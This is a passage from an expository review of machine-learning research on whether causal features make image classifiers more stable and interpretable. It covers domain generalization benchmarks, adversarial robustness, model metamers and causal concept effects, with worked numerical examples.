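This explains the results well, and Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory. But it doesn't justify the practical advice to train on causal features. These features had plain names, and the people sorting them could consult a research literature and a doctor. If they could not find a stable set of causes, someone judging the internal features of an image network has little chance of finding one.

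Machlanski and colleagues also object that nobody checked whether the features were stable before choosing them. Such a check requires labelled examples from the new environment, to measure how each feature relates to the outcome there. Someone who has those examples can select stable features without knowing what causes what, so adding the check would change the question.

A feature can be a cause even if its relation to the outcome changes between settings. Under the theory, only the relation between the outcome and all its causes together should stay the same. Suppose income depends on both age and education, and older people are better educated in one region than in another. The relation between age and income will then differ between the regions, even if age and education affect income in the same way in both.

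To show when causal features do help, Machlanski and colleagues generated artificial data in which the contribution of the non-causal features could change. In a simplified version of their example,

y = x + s·r + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a non-causal one, and s controls the relation between r and y. Let x, r and the noise be independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and let s be 1 in training. A model using both features learns to predict x + r. In a new environment it is wrong by (s − 1)r plus the noise, so its mean squared error is (s − 1)² + 1. A model using only x is wrong by s·r plus the noise, and its error is s² + 1.

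| Value of s in the new environment | Error using x and r | Error using x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The two models break even at s = 0.5. Dropping r pays only if its relation to y loses more than half its strength.

Calling x the causal feature is a problem here. If the formula is read as a causal equation, r is also a cause of y, since changing r would change y. Changing s then changes the mechanism that produces y, which the theory rules out.

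Making r an effect of y repairs the example. Let y = x + e and r = s·y + n, where x, e and n are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The model using x alone has an error of 1 for any s. With s = 1 in training, the best model using both features predicts (x + r)/2. Its error is 0.5 if s stays at 1, rises to 1 when s falls to about 0.38, and reaches 3.5 at s = −1. Using an effect of the label therefore still reduces error after a moderate change, but increases it after a large one.

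### A few labels from the new environment

Often nobody knows in advance how large the change will be, but someone can label a few examples after it happens. Kostin and colleagues analyse how much causal knowledge helps in that situation. Their skin cancer example has two causes of the disease, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄. They model the disease as a number, Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, and each symptom as Y plus its own noise, all with variance 1.

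The new group of patients differs from the old one by an added shift of size t in both causes and in symptom X₃. X₃ might be a sign that looks different on different skin tones. The mechanism behind X₄ stays the same. The table gives the error in the new group for models trained on the old one. The last row follows from the same equations.

| Features used | Error | At t = 0 | At t = 1 | At t = 3 |
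|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₁ only | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

The full model gives X₃ a weight of one third, so a shift of t in X₃ moves its predictions by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the squared error. The full model remains the best until t reaches √(3/2), or about 1.22. Beyond that point, a model that uses the causes and the stable symptom does better, while a model that uses only the causes is not the best at any value of t.

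A model that uses only some of the causes can do worse than one built without causal theory. If the available training groups differed only in X₁, invariant causal prediction would correctly identify X₁ as a cause but would identify no others. A model built on X₁ alone would fail badly when X₂ shifted.

Labelled examples from the new group can help choose between the rows of the table. If the old data are plentiful, roughly log(K)/Δ new labels are enough to choose among K candidate feature sets, where Δ is the margin between the best and the next best. The number of new labels must also meet a minimum that grows with the number of features. The margin between the full model and the one with the stable symptom is 0.056 at t = 1 and 0.83 at t = 3. Choosing correctly therefore takes about 15 times as many labels in the milder case, t = 1, although a wrong choice there also does less harm.

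To reach this rate, their procedure first trains a model on the new labels alone and rejects candidates that differ too much from it, which prevents the old data from doing harm. It then combines the remaining candidates, rejects those that are far from the combination, and repeats. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new labels may require a margin of about 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of labels. A margin of 0.01 would then take roughly 10,000 labels instead of 100, ignoring constants.

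In simulations of the skin cancer example, four labels were too few to reject the bad candidates after a medium shift, and longer lists of candidates led to larger errors. Eight labels reduced the problem. After a large shift, the procedure found the stable model even when its list contained all 16 subsets of the features, a list that can be written without any causal knowledge.

Causal knowledge is useful here mainly because it shortens the list of candidate feature sets. The theorem applies to any collection of feature sets, whatever the reason for choosing them. A shorter list matters more as the number of features grows, but it may not be available. On a real dataset of gene activity with many unobserved influences, invariance tests accepted none of the candidate sets, so Kostin and colleagues used all 512 instead.

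### What the image benchmarks could detect

Large comparisons on image data gave a result similar to the one for tabular data. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets, each covering several environments. They ran nine methods on it with consistent rules for choosing settings. Ordinary training, done carefully, matched or beat the best published results across the datasets. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that most earlier claimed gains came from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms.

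The choice of settings had also made IRM look better than it was on coloured digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. Their result is a reason to be cautious about wins on a single comparison, including StableNet's lead on PACS.

However, these benchmarks may not contain the kind of change that would expose a spurious feature. Suppose one classifier uses grass and labels 95% of the training pictures correctly, while another uses noses and labels 90% correctly. If the grass classifier's accuracy falls to 92% in the test environment and the nose classifier's stays at 90%, the grass classifier is still more accurate. It does worse only if its accuracy falls below 90%.

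Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks have this defect. They audited leading datasets and found that in most of them, classifiers that are more accurate in the training environments also tend to be more accurate in the test environment, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. This pattern should disappear if better classifiers owed their advantage to spurious features and the test environment made those features unreliable.

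*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, states that a test is informative only if the non-causal correlations reverse in the new environment or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. This condition is a more general form of the break-even point.

*Spawrious* (2023) supports the diagnosis, pointing out that most of the DomainBed datasets do not deliberately link the environment to the label. In a satellite-image benchmark, for example, the test pictures are several years newer than the training pictures, but nobody has reversed the correlations between region and label.

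Coloured digits are the main exception in DomainBed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the standard methods did poorly in the environment with the reversed colours. Adding another reversed environment to the training data helped more than the choice of method, and made the gap between the worst environment and the typical one much smaller.

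Methods designed for changing environments also don't always work well when a spurious cue reverses. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious cues to medical data. These methods improved significantly on ordinary training only when the cue was so strong that ordinary training did worse than chance once the cue flipped. Even then, they were still far less accurate than ordinary training was without the added cue.

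Other results are more encouraging. In *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) identify causal structures in which ordinary training already finds features that work in every environment. For structures in which it does not, they propose extra penalties. Nastl and Hardt cite this work as promising evidence on real images, which include wildlife photographs and a version of PACS with an added spurious correlation.

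The argument about defective benchmarks explains why a benefit from causal features might have gone unseen, but it does not show that the benefit exists. If the pictures people naturally collect seldom reverse a correlation, reversals may also be rare in ordinary use, and grass would usually be worth keeping as a feature.

### Pictures on which better classifiers do worse

The classifiers that are most accurate in training conditions might be the least accurate on only some of the pictures in a new environment, so average accuracy could hide the reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such pictures in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. For each image dataset, they trained between 944 and 4,200 classifiers of many designs, then searched the test environment for a subset of pictures on which accuracy tended to reverse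 in this way.

The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower between the two accuracies.

| Dataset | Pictures in the new environment | Largest subset with the reversed pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tissue slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from four photo collections (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
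| Tissue slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in four styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the wildlife cameras, the correlation was 0.89 over all the test pictures and −0.77 over a subset of 1,000. The X-ray result is the most striking because the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set but negative over a subset containing most of it.

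A search for negative correlations will naturally find some, so they need to be tested on classifiers that played no part in the search. Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset using some of the classifiers and measured the correlation on others, where it was still negative. Using entirely different families of network for the two steps changed the strength of the pattern but not the conclusion. Random subsets kept the usual positive correlation, and the pictures that classifiers most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method was not simply collecting hard pictures.

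It is less clear which features are responsible. In the wildlife set, the selected pictures included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, whereas the others looked more like the training pictures, with a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight. Daylight may therefore be one of the cues that mislead classifiers at a new location. Salaudeen and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Xiao and others of how backgrounds affect object recognition as evidence that animal classifiers can fail in new conditions. They used language models to describe how the selected pictures differed from the others, but the descriptions were inconsistent and unreliable. They add that people may be unable to perceive many of the features involved.

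The study shows that whatever made classifiers better in training conditions often made them worse on particular pictures. Reliance on spurious features would produce this pattern. But the study does not show that classifiers using causal features would have done better on those pictures, because none of the comparisons isolated such a classifier.

### Large pretrained models

Large models pretrained on huge collections of images and text complicate the question, because it is hard to know which conditions are new to them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of domain generalization does not explicitly address pretraining. A classifier may have seen millions of sketches during pretraining even if the benchmark's training set contains none.

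Salaudeen and colleagues also tested *vision-language models*, which learn to match pictures with text and can choose among labels without training on the dataset in question. They used the subsets on which the pattern had reversed for conventional classifiers, and it did not reverse for the vision-language models. The correlation between accuracy in the original training environments and accuracy on the selected pictures was 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for the wildlife cameras, 0.94 for the X-rays and, after rounding, 1.00 for the tissue slides.

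Salaudeen and colleagues caution against concluding from this that the larger models ignore the misleading cues. The vision-language models had no special training on either group of pictures, so neither group represents familiar conditions for them. Or, because many of these datasets are public, the models' training data may already have included all of the pictures. In either case, the comparison doesn't measure how a model performs when conditions differ from those in its training. The correlations also describe how the models rank against each other, not how accurate they are, so every model could share the same weakness.

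In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. The test of vision-language models neither confirms nor refutes this assumption. A more informative test would use pictures taken after a model's training data were collected, and would reverse a correlation the model is known to have learned.

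## Are features that resist small image changes easier to understand?

A classifier can fail when the scene changes, as when dogs move from grass to snow. It can also fail on a familiar scene if someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. An *adversarial example* is an image altered in this way to produce a wrong answer. A *robust feature* still predicts the label after an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each image. Many researchers expect robust features to be easier to understand. Some have argued that adversarial examples also arise from spurious correlations. If so, robust features would be a step towards causal ones.

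### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, scale each feature f of an image x to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature's usefulness, and its usefulness under attack, are

- E[y · f(x)]
- E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)]

where δ is any change small enough to be allowed. A feature is *useful but non-robust* if the first quantity is clearly positive and the second is negative.

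Suppose a classifier can measure two features of a picture, a bold one such as the animal's outline and a faint one such as a fine ripple in the pixel values. The adversary can shift either measurement by 0.2.

| Measurement | Average for dogs and cats | Standard deviation within each | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +1 and −1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Faint | +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.89 | −0.89 |

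The faint measurement is the better predictor because its values for dogs and cats barely overlap. But the adversary can reverse it with a shift that makes little difference to the bold measurement. Ordinary training does nothing to stop the classifier from using the faint measurement.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such patterns by training an ordinary classifier and using it to build a new training set. For each training picture, they chose a target category and searched for a tiny change that made the classifier assign the picture to that category. They then labeled the altered picture with the target category, so a picture that still looked exactly like a dog might be labeled "ship". Finally, they trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

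One version used random target categories, and another assigned them by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for instance, became a "ship". A classifier that learned from the second version to recognize dogs by how they look to people would label every ordinary dog a ship.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
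| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The fixed rule gave lower figures, but they are stronger evidence. With random labels, the tiny changes might have shifted visible features slightly towards the new label, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis that got a small amount of accuracy from this effect. Under the fixed rule, the visible features point to the wrong answer, so they can only have lowered the score.

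This experiment separates prediction from intelligibility more cleanly than the boxes and saliency maps of earlier studies. The new classifiers trained on pictures whose labels look wrong to a person, yet they learned features that work on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A saliency map smoothed until it resembled a dog would hide the ripple that produced the answer, so it would lack what Murdoch and colleagues call descriptive accuracy.

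However, people can make some sense of some adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people chose the label they thought a computer had given to an adversarial image. They chose correctly at rates well above chance for most of the images. The paper suggests that people may miss non-robust features because human acuity is limited, or because people cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image.

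### Are the hidden patterns real features?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reply in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a pattern may help one training method without containing much information about the image. They used Ilyas and colleagues' procedure to build robust and non-robust versions of two datasets, then trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, the networks learned to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. Li and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got from unaltered images.

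On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust pictures and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples made for a network trained one way also seldom worked on networks trained another way. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts specific to a training method.

The reply does not overturn the original finding about classifiers, since the non-robust Tiny-ImageNet pictures still gave a ratio of 0.645 with ordinary training. There is also little reason to expect a method that never uses labels to preserve a pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. Hidden patterns also occur in training without labels. When Li and colleagues built a non-robust dataset from a network that had learned by matching altered copies, the same kind of training on it reached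 60.0% accuracy, compared with 18.7% for training with labels. The useful hidden patterns therefore differed between methods.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a dataset meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a robust classifier. Li and colleagues tested such a classifier with a stronger attack and found that it classified only about 19% or 12% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, depending on how they limited the attack's changes to the pictures. Removing non-robust features from the training pictures is evidently not enough to make a classifier robust.

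*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) narrows the explanation further by separating adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not directly use them. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that both kinds could exist. Their experiment shows that hidden predictive features exist, but not that these features account for every adversarial example.

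*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival account, which attributes adversarial examples to superposition. A network in superposition stores more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts using small models and artificial data in which 70 of the features were designed to be non-robust. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly those 70, even in settings where an ordinary model kept every feature. Less overlap could make the remaining features easier to study one at a time, but features in artificial data don't look like anything a person could recognise.

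### What robust training does to a classifier

*Adversarial training* is the usual way to discourage non-robust features. For each training picture, the program finds the allowed change that increases the error most, then adjusts the network to answer correctly despite it.

The example with two measurements shows why this might help a reader. Suppose the measurements vary independently along bell curves. The best ordinary classifier weights each one by its average for dogs divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the bold measurement and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for the faint one. For data of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues show that training against an adversary replaces each variance v with

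v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ is smaller for a stronger adversary. Setting λ to 1 gives the second row of the table. The attack here may move the two measurements by a total distance of 0.2.

| Training | Weight on bold | Weight on faint | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 40 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Against an adversary | 0.38 | 0.10 | 84.7% | 79.4% |

The *gradient* of a classifier's score is the direction in which a small change to the picture would alter the score fastest. In this example, it is the pair of weights. The ordinary classifier's gradient points almost entirely at the ripple, while the robust classifier's points mainly at the outline, close to the difference between the average dog and the average cat. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports a similar contrast in image networks, where gradients line up with visible features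 such as edges after adversarial training.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) extend the claim from gradients to the network's internal representation. They report that robust representations are approximately invertible, which means that a program can reconstruct something close to the original image from the representation. They also report that people can visualise and manipulate the features directly.

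Robustness and readable gradients seem to promote each other. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have gradients that match human perception, and found that this made them more robust. But in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), gradients' alignment with human perception rose with robustness only up to an intermediate level, then fell. That study scored alignment with a software measure of visual similarity, so it didn't test how people would interpret the images.

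### Asking people what they recognise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this with human participants in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A *model metamer* is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activity at some stage of a network as a natural image does. A program makes one by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the activity matches. If the network had discarded only information that people also ignore, a metamer of a dog picture would still look like a dog.

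In each experiment, about 20 people viewed natural images and metamers and assigned each to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Feather and colleagues first tested ten standard networks, five of which had been trained on larger datasets. People usually recognised metamers from the early stages, but by the last stages their accuracy was close to chance. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. The networks classified these metamers as accurately as the natural images.

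Neither training without labels nor training networks to rely less on texture solved the problem, but adversarial training helped. People recognised metamers from each of the five robust networks in the main comparison significantly more often than those from the ordinary network. Training with random changes of the same size had no such benefit. Metamers from the robust networks' late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images. Feather and colleagues add that asking people to choose among 16 categories overstates how recognisable the metamers are, since people can beat chance even on badly distorted images.

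Robustness itself did not explain the improvement. Across 26 networks, more robust ones had more recognisable metamers (ρ = 0.73), but most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099). Two modified networks were about equally robust to attack, and both were more robust than the standard version, but people recognised one network's metamers much more easily than the other's.

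Feather and colleagues also compared recognition with the performance of 26 networks on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as line drawings and silhouettes. The correlations on two benchmarks were −0.16 and −0.17, and neither was significant. This result is directly relevant to the claim that causal features are both stable and intelligible, because the comparison measured a form of each property on the same networks and found no link between them. However, the networks were not restricted to causal features, and the benchmarks were not designed to reverse a correlation between object and background.

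Recognising a metamer is also a limited form of understanding. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that passed the image along unchanged would score perfectly. A metamer showing a dog on a lawn would also count as a success if people recognised the dog, but they would not learn from this whether the classifier relied on the dog or the lawn.

Studies from 2025 suggest that the result depends partly on how researchers choose the images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that metamers made from the late layers of a single network are unrecognisable, but shows that metamers matched to several networks at once can look natural. Much of what makes metamers strange is therefore specific to one network, which fits Feather and colleagues' finding that when people failed to recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually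 failed too.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search that doesn't follow gradients to find images that produce the same response in a network. When the images were matched at late stages of standard networks, other networks classified them far more accurately than they classified metamers. Unrecognisable metamers show that a network gives the same response to some meaningless images, but they may therefore not be typical of all the images that produce that response.

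Newer robust classifiers still categorize images differently from people. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between two categories for each picture. The four classifiers predicted 48.6% to 51.3% of individual choices, while the majority choice of other participants predicted 85.0% to 86.8%.

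The near-chance scores are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. If the two options were the answers of the disagreeing pair, one classifier had to be right whenever the other was wrong, so their average had to be 50%. The scores do indicate that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the rest. A fairer test used pictures designed to make other pairs of classifiers disagree. On these pictures, all four did better than chance but worse than the majority of other people, as did 17 other robust models.

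### Grass survives the attack

Even if robust features were always easy to recognise, they may not be causal. Slightly changing a few pixel values can erase a faint ripple, but it leaves a lawn that fills half the picture green. In the two-measurement example, robust training moved the gradient towards the difference between the average dog and the average cat. That difference includes grass if most of the dogs are standing on it.

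Adversarial training may increase a classifier's reliance on grass. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) uses a linear model to explain why. If the nose and grass scores are nearly identical in the training data, a classifier that gives the nose a weight of 1 makes almost the same predictions as one that gives each feature a weight of ½.

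Whether using the grass as well as the nose makes the classifier harder to attack depends on how the adversary's changes are limited. If their total length may be at most ε (an ℓ₂ limit), the adversary can move the score by ε when all the weight is on the nose, but by only about 0.71ε when the two features share the weight equally, so using the grass helps. If each feature may change by up to ε (an ℓ∞ limit), the adversary can move the score by ε either way. But if the grass score varies on a scale three times as large, a weight of ⅙ is enough for it to contribute as much as it did with a weight of ½. The adversary can then move the score by only 0.67ε, so using the grass again makes the classifier harder to attack.

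Moayeri and colleagues compared ordinary networks with 20 robust networks of two designs, half trained under an ℓ₂ limit and half under an ℓ∞ limit. In one test, they put objects on new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same category or from pictures chosen at random. Switching from same-category to random backgrounds reduced one ordinary network's accuracy by 9.7% in relative terms, compared with 18.9% for an ℓ₂ network of the same design. Nine of the ten ℓ₂ networks had a larger drop than their ordinary counterparts, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did.

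Another test used images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Mismatched backgrounds hurt the performance of all ten ℓ₂ networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks more than that of the ordinary networks. The evidence is therefore strong for ℓ₂ adversarial training and mixed for ℓ∞ adversarial training.

The same pattern appeared with photographs people took of household objects in their homes. Robust networks lost more accuracy on these than expected from their lower starting accuracy. They did not lose extra accuracy when noise or blur affected both the object and the background. Moayeri and colleagues also tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that the colour predicted the category. Networks trained on a stronger link between tint and category were more accurate under attack, as long as the test pictures kept the link, so a spurious feature can make a network more robust.

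Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that the trade-off can reverse. They studied linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. When the spurious correlation was moderate, ℓ∞ changes to the training data often reduced reliance on the spurious feature. When the correlation was very strong, they did so only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was clearer, both kinds of limit could increase reliance on it. The experiments used artificial data because it is hard to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real images. The result suggests that adversarial training would be most likely to increase the dog classifier's reliance on the lawn if the lawn were easier to detect than the dog.

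Whether a feature is robust and whether it lies on the object are separate matters, as some hypothetical examples show.

| | On the dog | In the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Survives small pixel changes | Nose | Lawn |
| Does not survive them | Fine ripple in the fur | Faint pattern left by the camera used in the park |

The choice of label determines which of these features are causal. If the label records the animal itself, the ripple, like the nose, is an effect of the dog and might be equally stable in new surroundings. If the label is an annotator's answer, a pattern too faint to influence anyone's answer cannot be a cause of it by Chalupka and colleagues' definition. A classifier restricted to causal features would then ignore the ripple and the camera pattern as well as the lawn.

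This is a better reason to think causal features are intelligible than their position on the object, because such features must at least affect people's answers, though they may still have no name.

In *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2023) tried to estimate causal features directly in adversarially trained networks. They adapted *instrumental variable regression*, which estimates a cause's effect despite hidden confounders by using a variable that influences the outcome only through the cause. For example, a lottery for gym membership could reveal the effect of exercise on health if winning affects health only by changing how much people exercise.

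In Kim and colleagues' version, one function estimates the causal features while an opposing function searches for the counterfactual cases that fit the estimate worst. They report that the estimated features are closely related to correct predictions under attack, and that using them in training improves robustness. They analyse the network's prediction as the outcome, so "causal" features here are those that drive the prediction, which could include background such as the lawn.

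## Is explaining the classifier the same as describing the world?

Kim, Lee and Ro looked for features that cause a network's prediction, whereas most advocates of causal features mean features that are causally related to the label. The two can be entirely different. For example, grass can cause a network to answer "dog" even though its average causal effect on the animal is zero.

To measure the effect of grass on the classifier, one can use the same formula with the classifier's output f(I) for the image I in place of the animal:

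E[f(I) | do(grass = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(grass = 0)]

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) call this quantity the *causal concept effect* in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. A concept here is anything in a picture that a person can name. If a classifier uses only the ground, the causal concept effect of grass is 1, because adding grass always produces the answer "dog" and removing it always produces "cat". If the classifier ignores the ground, the effect is 0. A classifier can also ignore features that dogs do have, such as tails, in which case removing the tail doesn't change its answer.

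The causes of a classifier's output are easier to investigate than the causes of the label, because anyone with access to the classifier can run it again on an altered picture. As Goyal and colleagues point out, the mechanism that leads from the image to the output is known in principle, while the process that produced the image usually isn't. However, it is hard to alter one concept in a photograph without changing anything else.

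### Is "it relies on grass" an interpretation?

Suppose an engineer edits grass into a hundred pictures of cats and the classifier classifies every one as a dog. "It relies on grass" is then a correct explanation of those outputs, and it is easy to understand. Since grass is only a spurious feature of dogs, it seems that a feature can be interpretable without any causal relation to the label.

Philosophical work on causal explanation supports this objection. Sani and colleagues rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which X helps to explain Y if some intervention on X would change Y. This is why a flagpole's height helps to explain the length of its shadow but not the reverse, although either length can be calculated from the other. If Y is the classifier's output, grass meets Woodward's condition. On his account, therefore, features that cause the output help to explain it,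 whatever their relation to the label.

Defenders of causal features can reply that a classifier may be easy to describe and still base its answers on features that a user cannot accept as reasons. Sani and colleagues mention a commercial skin cancer classifier whose answers depended significantly on whether the photograph contained violet highlighting. They argue that users want to know that an algorithm responds to the right aspects of its input, because artefacts may be absent in other settings and some cues are unfair.

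That is a good reason not to use such a classifier. But a doctor who rejects violet highlighting as a reason for a diagnosis already understands what the classifier does, and she objects because she thinks it is a bad classifier. If interpretability were defined to require acceptable reasons, causal features would be more interpretable partly by definition, and experiments on understanding would have little bearing on whether they are. Acceptable reasons also need not be causes, since few people would object to a dog classifier that relied on noses.

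A more modest reply is that a classifier that relies on an animal's surroundings may need a much longer description than "grass", because real surroundings contain many cues, such as grass, leashes and the blur of a particular camera. This may be true, but a classifier restricted to the animal could use just as many cues.

### When correlation gives the wrong explanation

The objection assumes that the explanation is correct, and a feature's correlation with the output is not enough to establish that. In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 dogs and 10 of the 100 cats are on grass. A classifier that uses only noses and never makes a mistake answers "dog" for 90 of the 100 pictures with grass and 10 of the 100 without, a difference of 0.8. Yet removing the grass from every picture would not change any of its answers, so the causal effect of grass on its output is zero. For a classifier that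 uses only grass, the difference and the causal effect would both be 1. An auditor who compared answers with and without grass, but edited no pictures, would see differences of 0.8 and 1 and might well suspect that both classifiers rely on grass.

Goyal and colleagues ran this kind of test on artificial pictures of single bars. The classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. Because they controlled how the pictures were made, they could change only the bar's colour and record the exact change in output. They compared that change with the simple correlation score and with the results of TCAV, a popular method. TCAV uses example pictures of a concept to find a direction for it inside the network, then checks whether moving in that direction would raise the score for a label.

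| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect of colour | Correlation score | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network ignored colour. A perfect classifier that ignored colour would have a correlation score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, almost exactly the measured score. TCAV nevertheless gave colour a score of 0.76. In the other rows the network did use colour, but both of the other scores overstated how much.

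Real photographs don't let us change one concept and leave everything else the same, so Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator, a variational autoencoder, to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. For the bars, its estimates of the concept's effect were close to the truth, at 0.59 for the last row and 0.02 for the first. A version that starts from an existing picture and changes the concept was less accurate. It gave 0.30 for the last row and 0.04 for the second, where the true effect was 0.39.

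The generator also worked fairly well on photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. When the object appeared in 95% of the bathrooms and 5% of the showers, its true effect was 0.604, the generator's estimate was 0.543 and TCAV's was 0.988. But a generator learns from the same correlated pictures as the classifier. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, the generator may add a car along with a requested bicycle, and the estimate will mix the two effects. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this won't happen.

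### Causes of the output without editing

Sani and colleagues use unedited photographs that people have annotated with named features. They add the classifier's output for each photograph and apply a *causal discovery* algorithm to the resulting table. The algorithm finds which causal graphs fit the correlations. It must treat the output as an effect, since a classifier's output cannot change what is in the picture.

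Sani and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation adapted from Chalupka and colleagues' bar pictures. The pictures contained bars, circles and rectangles, and the network had to predict a behaviour that a vertical bar or a circle made more likely. Circles and horizontal bars also made rectangles more common, so rectangles correlated with the behaviour without affecting it. The researchers trained a network to 81% accuracy, then deliberately left circles off the list of named features.

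The horizontal bars make it possible to rule out the rectangle as a cause. If rectangles affected the output, horizontal bars would affect it too, by making rectangles more common. But once the vertical bar is held fixed, horizontal bars do not help predict the output. The algorithm identified the vertical bar, but not the rectangle, as a possible cause of the output. It attributed the rectangle's correlation with the output to a common cause missing from the table, which was in fact the circle.

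The main test used a network that sorted photographs of birds into nine broad groups with 87% accuracy. Sani and colleagues condensed 312 annotations into 26 features, such as back pattern and throat colour, and ran the algorithm on 50 resampled versions of the data. The algorithm most consistently marked wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes of the network's answer.

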